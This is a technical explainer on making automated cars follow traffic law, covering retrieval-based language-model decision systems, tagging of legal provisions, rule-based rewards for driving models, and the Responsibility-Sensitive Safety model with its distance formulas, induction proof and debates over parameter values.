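- Search software compares the query with a collection of legal documents, first by paragraph and then by sentence, and returns the five closest sentences.
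- GPT-4o selects the rules that apply and separates mandatory ones from safety advice.
- It then judges each manoeuvre on a short list, such as going straight on while slowing down, and the system keeps those that are both lawful and safe.

The collection contained parts of Boston's traffic rules, Massachusetts law and the state driver's manual, along with twelve court cases and ten driving customs. On 30 scenarios described in words, the retrieved text raised the share of correct decisions from 76% to 100%. Without it, for example, the model judged overtaking at an intersection lawful, though a city rule forbids it. But the researchers had found these scenarios by looking for difficult cases in Boston's regulations and the driver's manual, so the search was likely to find an answer. They also chose 35 samples from recorded drives in Boston and Singapore where traffic rules mattered, and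 the system got 32 right.

Cai and colleagues also ran the system in a real car around the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles, this time with Californian rules. A human drove while the software made decisions without controlling the car. They show two correct decisions from these drives but give no overall accuracy.

In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues describe a system by Han and colleagues in which retrieved law constrains the planner more directly. The system finds the relevant rules in a regulation database and removes the manoeuvres that would break them. In a no-passing zone, for instance, the planner can no longer change lanes to overtake. Because the retrieved rule is a hard constraint on behaviour planning, a wrongly retrieved rule would also block a lawful manoeuvre.

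### Matching provisions to scenes with a taxonomy

Searching for laws by similar wording can easily return the wrong one. At a work zone, the search may find general speed limits and miss the duties specific to work zones. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* by describing laws and scenes with the same set of labels.

Their taxonomy of traffic scenarios has 227 nodes under six headings: road, infrastructure, traffic management, environment, objects and digital information. Each node provides a tag, such as "road / intersection / T-intersection". They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and tagged each by hand, which gave them training data and correct answers for the test.

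A language model, Qwen3-8B, then learns to assign the tags. For every pair of provision and tag, it outputs yes or no to indicate whether the provision describes a scenario that includes the tag. Each tag has an "anchor", a sequence of 20 learned vectors that the software adds to the model's input alongside the words. Training adjusts only the anchors, leaving the model itself unchanged, until the outputs match the hand-made tags as closely as possible.

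| Method, all with Qwen3-8B | Assigned tags that were wrong | Applicable tags missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 81% | 4% |
| Question plus retrieved passages | 60% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on tagged provisions | 13% | 61% |
| Written definition for each tag | 29% | 8% |
| Learned anchor for each tag | 24% | 5% |

With a plain prompt, the model assigned far too many tags. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, it often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" as well, presumably because these things usually occur together. After fine-tuning, it assigned so few tags that it missed most of those that applied. The anchors did best on a measure that combines both kinds of error, scoring 0.804 out of 1 against 0.513 for retrieval. But written definitions reached 0.764, so most of the improvement over retrieval doesn't depend on learned vectors. Engineers might reasonably accept the slightly lower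 score because they can read and correct a written definition.

When the car meets a scene, the software collects the scene's tags in a set *Q*, including the more general tags above each one. It retrieves a provision if the provision's own set of tags, *K*, lies entirely within *Q*:

$$K\subseteq Q$$

Suppose the provision on stop signs has the tags "intersection" and "stop sign". Under this test, if the model wrongly adds "crosswalk", the software will miss the provision at every intersection without a crosswalk. If the model leaves out "stop sign", the software will treat the provision as relevant at every intersection, even those without a stop sign.

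The language model then turns the retrieved provisions into a list of things the car must do and a list of things it must not do. Jian and colleagues tested this on 5,897 recorded Chinese scenarios, which they reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. Their method scored 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, roughly double the best alternatives' scores of 0.364 and 0.390. The gains of 36.9% and 38.2% in their abstract are differences in percentage points. Both scores measure how many individual words the output shares with a hand-written reference. A requirement to yield to the wrong road user could still share most of its words with the correct one, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean 77% of the requirements were right.

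Without help, the same model scored below 0.25 on both lists, although it did well on questions from the driving-licence exam. It had evidently learned much of the law's wording but could not identify which parts applied to a given road.

Jian and colleagues then attached the derived requirements to OpenStreetMap, a free online map, for more than 1,500 km of road in nine US and Chinese areas where driverless taxis operate. This added a compliance layer to the map, which a planner could use to look up what the car must and must not do on a stretch of road. They demonstrated the layer in a traffic simulator.

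They also built a runtime monitor and used it on 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 scenes designed to provoke violations. A monitor in the boot of each car received data on the movements of the car and the virtual road users and checked them against the law. It recorded 85% of the systems illegally crossing or straddling lane markings, and more than half failing to yield properly to road users with priority, such as pedestrians at marked crosswalks.

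Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is good evidence that the derived rules can detect real violations when the software receives every road user's movements directly. The results don't show whether a car's own cameras could supply that information. The monitor also only reports violations and doesn't steer or brake the car.

### Driving models that take language as input

A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes camera images and text and produces driving commands. A developer could include a traffic rule in its text input, such as "turning right on red is illegal here", but the car might not follow it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists how to reliably measure instruction following and safety among the field's open problems.

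The law can also enter through the reward. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that receives a camera image, the car's state and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation. They first trained it to copy expert driving. They then had it try several actions in each scene and rewarded each one as follows:

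$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

*n* is the number of rules that apply, $s_r$ is 1 if the action keeps rule *r* and −1 if it breaks it, and $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules kept. The last term penalises the distance between the action *a* and the expert's action $a^*$. If three rules apply and the action matches the expert's, keeping all three earns 1.05 and keeping only two earns about 0.37.

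The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the UK Highway Code. The rules cover speed for the conditions, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists, but not stop signs. A second model, which accepts images, determines which conditions hold in the scene, such as a wet road.

The model passed 97.6% of rule checks, up from 92.9% after the first stage, but Dagda and colleagues used the same checks for training and testing. If the second model overlooks a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply and the software records no violation. The test also used stored data from the CARLA driving simulator and projected each action only a short time ahead, so it didn't show how the model would handle situations created by its own driving.

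*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that accept images and text, using multiple-choice questions about simulated traffic scenes. The models' accuracy fell as more rules applied at once, and it fell most when one rule required what another forbade. Thirty human drivers answered over 98% of a sample of the questions correctly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

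### What legal text makes easier, and what it lacks

Retrieval lets developers adapt a system to a new place by changing its documents. Cai and colleagues replaced the Boston rules with Singapore's, and the system correctly rejected a right turn on red that is legal in Boston. This is an easy example, because traffic in Singapore keeps left and a right turn there crosses the oncoming lanes. Jian and colleagues measured accuracy only on Chinese law, although their map layer includes American roads.

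Retrieval should also make amendments easier to handle, because developers can replace a provision on the day its new version takes effect, though they would still have to test how the car's behaviour changes. It can help explain decisions too. Cai and colleagues' system lists the rules behind its verdict, so an engineer can check whether they exist and apply. The accompanying reasoning is less reliable evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible justification that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

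Legal text omits some thresholds that planners need, such as the measured speed that counts as stopped. A better language model could suggest a number, but someone would still have to justify it.

The car must also perceive whether a rule applies to it. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) addresses part of this problem, which is determining which lanes a traffic sign governs. A camera on a main road may pick up a stop sign meant for a side street. Even if the system retrieves the right provision for that sign, the car would be wrong to stop and could cause a rear-end collision.

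Response time limits where retrieval can be used. Cai and colleagues' system took 2 seconds on average when it gave a full explanation and 0.67 seconds when it gave only a verdict and rule numbers. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds. Cai and colleagues consider the system fast enough to choose manoeuvres about once a second while other software handles the trajectory. That seems reasonable for responding to a stop sign visible from far away, but not to a child who runs into the road.

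None of these accuracy figures is a guarantee, so some designs restrict what the language model can affect. *SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model's decisions with reachability analysis, a method for calculating which states a vehicle could reach. *SAGE* (2026), which plans paths through work zones, uses the language model only to help choose among paths that other software has generated. A separate step checks the chosen path and, if it breaks a rule, searches for a similar one that passes. If the language model's answer is missing, unreadable or rejected, the system selects a path by geometry alone.

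## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: definitions, formula and proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Most of the formulas and language-model systems described so far start from the traffic code, but *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil liability for harm. It turns one interpretation of that duty into formulas for how much room a careful driver leaves and how that driver reacts when there is less room than that.

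Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) separates explicit rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance, and describes the explicit ones as easy for an automated car to follow. That description is optimistic, because a stop-sign formula needs many thresholds, but it explains why RSS has no rule about stopping at a sign. In RSS a stop sign only determines who has priority, so a car that rolls past one at walking pace onto an empty road complies with RSS even though it breaks the traffic code.

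### The duty of care in five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a model that they could prove correct, because road tests alone can't show that a car is safe enough. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. To show statistically that a car meets this target, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. Even then, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would have about a 37% chance of completing a billion test hours without one.

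RSS rests on five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be cautious where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their version of these rules to agree with how people understand the law, let a car drive assertively enough not to block traffic, and allow engineers to verify that a car follows the rules.

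### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. RSS calls the distance between them safe if the rear car could avoid a collision in the following worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows until it stops. The rear car accelerates as hard as the model allows during its response time, and only then brakes, at a moderate rate, until it stops too. The smallest safe distance is:

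$$d=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least the rear car will brake after the response time.
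- $b_{\max}$ is the most the front car might brake.

The formula follows from adding up distances:

1. During the response time, the rear car covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$, and its speed rises to $v_r+\rho a$.
2. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers $v^2/(2b)$. For the rear car this gives $(v_r+\rho a)^2/(2b_{\min})$.
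3. The front car covers $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before it stops.
4. The initial gap must be larger than the rear car's total distance minus the front car's. If the result is negative, because the front car is much faster, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres during the response time and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 43.2 metres, slightly more than the 40 metres that the two-second rule gives at this speed.

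These values are only examples, and the distance depends heavily on them:

| Illustrative values | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5, *a* = 3, $b_{\min}$ = 4, $b_{\max}$ = 8 | 43.2 m | 2.2 s |
| Rear car brakes harder ($b_{\min}$ = 6) | 23.9 m | 1.2 s |
| Front car can stop instantly ($b_{\max}$ infinite) | 68.2 m | 3.4 s |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate while responding (*a* = 0) | 35.0 m | 1.8 s |

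If engineers assume that their car will brake harder in an emergency, it may follow much more closely. If they assume that the front car could stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the distance grows to 68.2 metres, the same as for a stationary car ahead. With *a* = 0, the formula becomes the one that Maierhofer and colleagues derived from the German traffic code, so in this example the allowance for acceleration accounts for 8 metres of the RSS distance.

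The calculation compares the cars' final positions, so it doesn't rule out a collision before they stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, rules this out by comparing the cars' speeds. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The distance between the cars may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. It is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula covers both moments.

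This argument depends on $b_{\min}$ being smaller than $b_{\max}$. Suppose instead that the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with no response time. The formula then gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the rear car would close in by 12.5 metres during the first 2.5 seconds, so if it started 7 metres behind, it would hit the front car despite starting farther back than the formula requires.

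### Dangerous situations and the proper response

When the following distance falls below the safe minimum, the situation is longitudinally dangerous, meaning dangerous along the direction of the lane. The danger threshold is the moment when the current, unbroken spell of danger began. From then on the proper response applies, which is a set of limits on what each car may do:

- During the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*.
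- After that, it must brake by at least $b_{\min}$ until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.
- The front car may brake, but by no more than $b_{\max}$.

A situation can be "dangerous" in this sense without a crash being imminent. In the example, a gap of 43 metres is dangerous because it is 20 centimetres too short, although a passenger would notice nothing unusual. The required response may be very brief. If the front car keeps its speed and the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the required distance falls by about 2.3 metres and the situation is safe again.

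When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both must brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. If each car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the same values give a safe distance of about 136 metres.

### Lateral distance and the two directions together

Lateral distance is the space between two cars measured across the road. RSS uses a similar worst case for it. During the response time both cars accelerate sideways towards each other, and afterwards each reduces its sideways speed to zero. The distance is safe if a small margin μ (mu) still remains between them. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the sideways speeds at which the cars approach each other, and neither car is moving away, the smallest safe distance is:

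$$d_{\text{lat}}=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_i\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{lat}}\rho^2+\frac{(u_i+\rho a_{\text{lat}})^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $a_{\text{lat}}$ is the largest sideways acceleration during the response time and $b_{\text{lat}}$ is the smallest sideways braking after it. The values used here, again only as an illustration, are ρ = 0.5 seconds, $a_{\text{lat}}$ = 0.2 metres per second squared, $b_{\text{lat}}$ = 0.8 metres per second squared and μ = 0.3 metres. With these values, two cars that keep straight in neighbouring lanes need about 0.36 metres between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 metres per second, they need 0.83 metres.

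No car drives perfectly straight, so RSS ignores sideways movements that stay within a small range around the car's position and counts only sustained movement in one direction. Without this tolerance, the model would treat ordinary wobbling in a lane as the start of a lane change.

A situation is dangerous only if the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. If an unsafe longitudinal distance were enough, a car could never overtake another on a motorway, because cars side by side have no longitudinal distance between them. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) states this as a comparison of two threshold times. The response is to brake along the lane if the longitudinal distance became unsafe last, and to stop moving sideways towards the other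 car if the lateral distance did.

RSS distinguishes a reasonable lane change from a reckless one by which distance, lateral or longitudinal, became unsafe last. Suppose a car moves into the automated car's lane 60 metres ahead, where the safe distance is 43 metres. The lateral distance is now unsafe because the cars are in line, but the longitudinal distance is still safe. If the gap later shrinks below 43 metres, the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe last, and the automated car has to brake. If the other car moves over only 10 metres ahead, the longitudinal distance was already unsafe before it changed lanes. The lateral distance becomes unsafe last, so the car cutting in must stop its sideways movement. Under this part of the model, the automated car has nothing to correct because it is already keeping to its lane.

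In practice it would do more than that. According to Mobileye, a human driver in this position instinctively brakes a little to restore the gap and steers away if a crash seems imminent. The company presents its lateral rule as a formal version of this behaviour.

### Right of way

When two cars' routes cross at a junction, RSS gives one route priority based on signs, lane markings or traffic lights. As long as the car without priority can stop before the crossing by braking at $b_{\min}$, the situation counts as safe and the car with priority can drive on at normal speed. If the car without priority gets too close to stop at that rate, the situation becomes dangerous and that car has to brake.

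A green light gives a route priority over routes with a red light, but it doesn't permit anyone to hit a car that is already in the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the simpler rule that a driver who enters on red is always responsible for a crash, because a car may have entered the junction lawfully and become stuck there. With the illustrative values above, a car at 50 km/h needs about 37 metres to stop. If the stuck car is visible from farther away than that, the automated car has enough room to stop and must do so.

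Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies the same reasoning to a pedestrian waiting at a red light. An approaching car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car must brake if it still has a safe distance, but it is not responsible for a collision if the distance is already too short.

RSS applies whether the stop sign is for another driver or for the automated car. *RSS Explained* describes a T-junction where another driver runs a stop sign in front of an automated car. The automated car has priority, but it still has to respond to the danger. When the stop sign is for the automated car, RSS helps to determine how large a gap in the traffic it needs, which Schwammberger and Alves left open in their version of the British rule. If a car is approaching on the main road at 50 km/h, the automated car should not enter that lane when the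 other car is less than about 37 metres, or 2.7 seconds, away.

This is a minimum for avoiding a crash and a poor guide to good driving. A driver on the main road who had to brake to a standstill would probably feel that the other vehicle had not given way, and a traffic officer might well agree. To comply with the duty to give way, the planner needs a larger gap, which has to be defined separately from the RSS distance.

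### Limited visibility

RSS also applies to road users that the car can't see. If the planner assumed that an unseen car or pedestrian could be at any hidden position and moving at any possible speed, the automated car would hardly be able to move. In an earlier version of the paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a child who runs out from between parked cars at 10 km/h and is invisible to the automated car until the last moment. Under worst-case assumptions, the automated car would have to stay below 1 metre per second, even 5 metres to the side of the parked cars.

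Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows the planner to rule out unreasonable situations. For example, a driver leaves a car park onto a narrow street with a limit of 30 km/h and can't see past a building. The driver can reasonably assume that nobody is coming at more than 60 km/h, and so can edge out slowly to see more of the street. The planner can do the same calculation by placing an imaginary car at the edge of the hidden area.

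The planner may also assume that other road users respond properly to one another. Suppose the automated car follows another at 30 metres per second, and a stationary car is hidden in front of both. To guard against this, the automated car would have to stay about 45 metres behind the car in front, even if it could brake very hard, at 10 metres per second squared. Drivers on busy motorways often leave a smaller gap. RSS lets the automated car assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance and will brake in time.

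If the car in front swerves at the last second instead, the assumption was wrong. The automated car must brake as soon as it sees the stationary car, and swerve as well if it can. If the two still collide, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the model may not identify a responsible party, because the driver who behaved improperly was not in the collision.

Mobileye defends such assumptions by pointing out that the safest policy on a residential street would be to drive extremely slowly, which no human driver does and which would block traffic. This is a fair description of how people drive, but it makes "reasonable" a judgment about acceptable risk that can't be derived mathematically. Near a school, for instance, *RSS Explained* considers it reasonable to expect that someone will step into the road.

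### Evasive manoeuvres

A danger can appear too suddenly for the car to stop in its lane, as when a mattress falls off a lorry. The fifth rule then requires the car to swerve if it can do so without causing another crash. The planner therefore has to check the space the car would swerve into against all the other road users there.

Mobileye's publications differ on whether a car may break a traffic rule to avoid a crash. In 2019 the company wrote that a car must avoid the crash if it can do so "safely and legally". On its current RSS page, Mobileye puts avoiding the crash first, even when the manoeuvre breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders. The later version is closer to what most people would expect of a careful driver, but it raises the general question of which rules a planner may break to follow other rules.

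Swerving is a last resort here, so the following-distance formula doesn't account for it. Hasuo mentions an extension of RSS by other researchers in which swerving counts as a proper response. This allows cars to follow each other more closely, because a car needs less room to go around an obstacle than to stop behind it.

### The proof by induction

An action that seems harmless now might contribute to a crash ten minutes later, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a butterfly effect. No computer could check every possible future, so they use mathematical induction, which proves that a statement holds at the first step and that if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

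For a car that follows another, the argument runs as follows:

1. At the start, the distance between the cars is safe, so they are not touching.
2. As long as the distance remains safe, there is still no collision, and the rear car may do whatever its planner prefers.
3. If the distance becomes unsafe, the danger threshold marks when this happened. The distance was safe until then.
4. From that moment, the rear car follows the proper response. The definition of a safe distance already covers the worst that can happen during this response, so the cars don't collide.
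5. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the distance is safe, the argument starts again from step 2. If the rear car has stopped, it stays where it is until the distance is safe.

Every moment of the drive falls under one of these steps, so the rear car never hits the front car.

The proof works because, at any safe moment, the car could respond properly from then on and stop without a collision. The planner only has to make sure that its next action preserves this option, rather than prove that its whole ten-second trajectory is safe, because it will plan again a fraction of a second later and can still brake then. This requires the response time ρ to be longer than the interval between two decisions.

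The same argument extends to lateral distances, with "stop moving sideways" in place of "brake". If two cars collide, the longitudinal and lateral distances must both have been unsafe just before, so there was a danger threshold and a proper response for each car. If both cars had responded properly, they would not have collided. At least one therefore did not, and RSS defines that car as responsible.

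### Why pairwise checks are enough

Ten cars could move together in an enormous number of ways, so under RSS the software checks the automated car against one other road user at a time. This is enough because a state is unsafe only if the automated car could be responsible for a crash with some particular road user.

Each check either sets a limit on the planner or leaves it unrestricted, and the planner applies the strictest limit in each direction. Suppose a car ahead is too close, so the automated car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. Another car is too close behind, so it must brake at no more than 8. Any braking rate from 4 to 8 satisfies both limits. If cars are also too close on the left and right, the automated car may not move towards either, so it keeps straight.

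This works only if the limits never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define the proper response relative to the road. If the rule were "move away from the other car", a car with others on both sides could be required to move in opposite directions. Because the response is always to brake along the lane or stop moving across it, a car that does both satisfies every limit.

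A pairwise check doesn't make the automated car responsible for everything that happens around it. If it brakes properly and the car behind hits it, the car behind was too close or reacted too late. A car boxed in on all sides can't avoid a crash if its neighbours steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to show why no planner can guarantee that its car will never be in a crash.

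### What the theorem promises

The theorem guarantees that no collisions will occur if all road users follow the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and extend the proof to hidden road users who also follow the rules. The guarantee is weaker for a single automated car among human drivers. The car may still be in a collision, but it will not be responsible for one if it always responds properly.

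Both promises depend on conditions in the real world:

- The car responds within ρ and can brake at $b_{\min}$ on the road surface it is driving on.
- The other road users stay within the assumed limits, such as $b_{\max}$ for a car in front.
- The car measures positions and speeds correctly and detects every relevant road user it could see.
- The drive starts in a safe state.
- Engineers have worked out the right definitions for the type of road and situation.

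A proof that assumes a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared does not guarantee that it will stop in time on an icy road where it can only brake at 2. The parameter values therefore matter as much as the proof, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave them to discussion with regulators.

They treat errors in perception separately. Their design has three subsystems based on different technologies, such as cameras and radar, and the car considers a situation safe if at least two of the three do. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability *p* at most, and reports a false one with probability *p* at most, then the probability that the whole system makes either mistake is at most:

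$$6\,c\,p^2$$

The number *c* describes how strongly the errors coincide and is 1 if they are independent. With *p* at one in 100,000 per hour and *c* = 1, the system would make fewer than one such mistake in a billion hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which is feasible. But if two subsystems fail together in heavy snow ten times as often as independent ones would, the bound rises to six mistakes per billion hours, above the target.

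"Responsible" is also a defined term in this theorem, meaning that a road user did not follow the proper response. A court may apply a different standard. Hasuo argues that a clear boundary of responsibility would reduce the liability risk that discourages manufacturers. That reduction would require courts or legislators to accept the definition, much as Rizaldi and Althoff's argument about formalized traffic rules requires them to accept the formulas.

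### RSS as a limit on the planner's choices

RSS rules out dangerous actions but doesn't rank the rest, so a car that stayed parked in its garage would comply. The planner still needs a way to choose a good action, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe one.

They start from the problem that there are too many possible trajectories. With ten levels of acceleration along the road and ten across it, the planner has 100 options at every step. If it decides every 0.1 seconds, a single second of driving already allows 100 to the power of 10 sequences. They replace these with "semantic" actions, which resemble the instructions a parent might give to a teenager who has just passed the driving test, such as "follow that car" or "overtake on the left". Each action combines several choices:

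- There are 16 lateral goals, with four positions in each of up to four lanes.
- There are about 60 longitudinal goals. Of these, 48 are positions in front of or behind one of eight other cars at one of three distances. Another 10 are target speeds, and 2 are speeds required at a certain place.
- There are 15 ways of carrying the goals out, from three levels of aggressiveness and five ways of timing the sideways movement relative to the change in speed.

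Multiplying these together gives 14,400 actions. Each corresponds to a trajectory that may last ten seconds, and simple formulas give its exact shape. The planner represents the stop sign as a longitudinal goal of zero speed at the stop line. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, with plausible reasons but no proof, that this set of actions includes every short-term movement a driver would want to make.

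The planner then gives each action *a* in the current situation *s* a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for its long-term quality, which can reflect comfort, progress and whether the car will reach its exit. The planner can often calculate this score by averaging a reward over the trajectory. Machine learning can help in harder cases, such as when the car is behind a slow truck shortly before its exit. Overtaking then only makes sense if the car can get back into the exit lane in time, and an average over the overtaking manoeuvre doesn't include what happens afterwards.

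With RSS as a hard constraint, the planner takes the best action from those that remain:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{RSS}}(s)}Q(s,a)$$

$A_{\text{RSS}}(s)$ is the set of actions that comply with RSS in situation *s*. The planner can choose only actions in this set, even if an action outside it has a higher score.

The early version of the paper gives a simple test for whether an action belongs to the set when the car is following another. The planner assumes that the front car will brake as hard as possible until the next decision, and checks whether the distance will still be safe then. The table below applies this test to the two cars at 20 metres per second, with a decision every 0.1 seconds and the same illustrative values as before.

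| Action of the rear car | Safe distance needed after 0.1 s | Allowed at a gap of 50 m? | Allowed at a gap of 44 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 46.9 m | Yes | No |
| Keep its speed | 45.1 m | Yes | No |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 43.9 m | Yes | Yes |

At 50 metres, the planner can choose whichever action scores highest. At 44 metres, it has to brake at about 2 metres per second squared or more, even if accelerating scores highest. The test is stricter than the definition of a dangerous situation, since a gap of 44 metres is still safe at that moment. This prevents the car from entering a dangerous situation.

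This test doesn't depend on how the planner produced the score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a system can therefore contain a learned component, as long as the formulas check its actions while the car drives. *RSS Explained* likewise describes RSS as a layer separate from the AI-based decision-making software. An engineer can calculate whether a lane change leaves enough room even without being able to explain why a neural network proposed it.

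Hasuo connects RSS with the simplex architecture, an older control engineering design that switches between a complex controller that drives well but is hard to analyse and a simple one that is easy to analyse. In the RSS version, the complex controller is the ordinary planner, and the simple one carries out proper responses. The switch acts as a runtime monitor. It checks the safe distances, hands control to the simple controller just before a distance becomes unsafe, and returns it to the planner once the distance is comfortable again. The car therefore always has a tested alternative when the monitor rejects a plan.

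Where no RSS rule exists yet, Hasuo would rely on the ordinary planner. This makes the design useful long before the rules are complete, but the safety proof covers only situations that have rules. Each new type of junction or manoeuvre needs its own definitions and proof.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the RSS limits for extreme cases and expect a comfortable planner to keep well away from them most of the time. Ideally, a passenger would notice RSS only when another driver does something unexpected. Mobileye says that RSS is the basis of the driving policy in its own automated vehicles.

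## Who sets the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and when its assumptions fail

The RSS proof works with many different braking rates and response times, so someone has to choose them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness. The maximum braking rate of the car ahead is unknown, so engineers have to assume one. If they assume an extremely high rate, the assumption will almost never be wrong, but the automated car will leave such large gaps that it disrupts traffic. If they assume a low rate, the car can keep up with traffic, but the proof no longer covers a front car that brakes harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, which could differ between automated cars and human drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

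At a stop sign, these values affect when the automated car pulls out. With the illustrative values used so far, a car approaching on the main road at 50 km/h must be at least 37 metres, or 2.7 seconds, away before the automated car can go. If engineers assume that the approaching driver will brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, 27 metres is enough, or just under 2 seconds. With a gap of 2.3 seconds, an automated car that complies with RSS would therefore wait if its engineers had assumed 4 and go if they had assumed 6.

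### Published values

Researchers and companies have proposed various values for the parameters. Hasuo gives one set as an example. Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre use another to simulate motorway driving in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). The last column of the table gives the RSS formula's result for two cars both travelling at 20 metres per second.

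| Values | ρ | *a* | $b_{\min}$ | $b_{\max}$ | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration used so far | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34 m |
| Mattas and colleagues | 0.75 s | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 24 m |

Mattas and colleagues get the shortest distance despite the slowest response, partly because they interpret $b_{\min}$ differently. Hasuo defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Mattas and colleagues define it as an estimate of the hardest braking the car can manage. A regulator would have to settle such definitions before choosing numbers.

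The chip maker Intel publishes an open-source RSS library. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes the library's values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

### Fitting the values to recorded driving

Some researchers calibrate RSS by searching for parameter values that work well on recordings of everyday driving. In *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, Xu, Wang and colleagues selected safety-critical car-following moments from recordings made in Shanghai, then adjusted the parameters with a search algorithm designed to find good compromises between several aims. According to *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model*, the calibrated model was safer than both the original model and the human drivers. This result is encouraging, but it covers only car-following in one city.

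Because crashes are rare in such recordings, *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes a method that uses ordinary driving as well as dangerous moments, and evaluates the result on data from Los Angeles. According to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility also wants to derive values for a set of safety measures from existing US recordings. The institute is not disinterested, because Mobileye is a member.

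The number of human drivers who count as unsafe depends on the RSS parameter values. In the motorway test by Maierhofer and colleagues, 37% of vehicles failed a rule that required a following distance of only about 14 metres at 130 km/h. The illustrative RSS values would require about 114 metres at that speed, so many more drivers would fail. Engineers could choose values that most drivers meet, but if most drivers follow too closely, the automated car would too.

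### What IEEE 2846 specifies

The IEEE 2846-2022 standard specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) explain in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* that the standard expresses these assumptions as bounds on quantities such as speed and acceleration. They list only one bound for a car following another, on how hard the front car might brake, and nine for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

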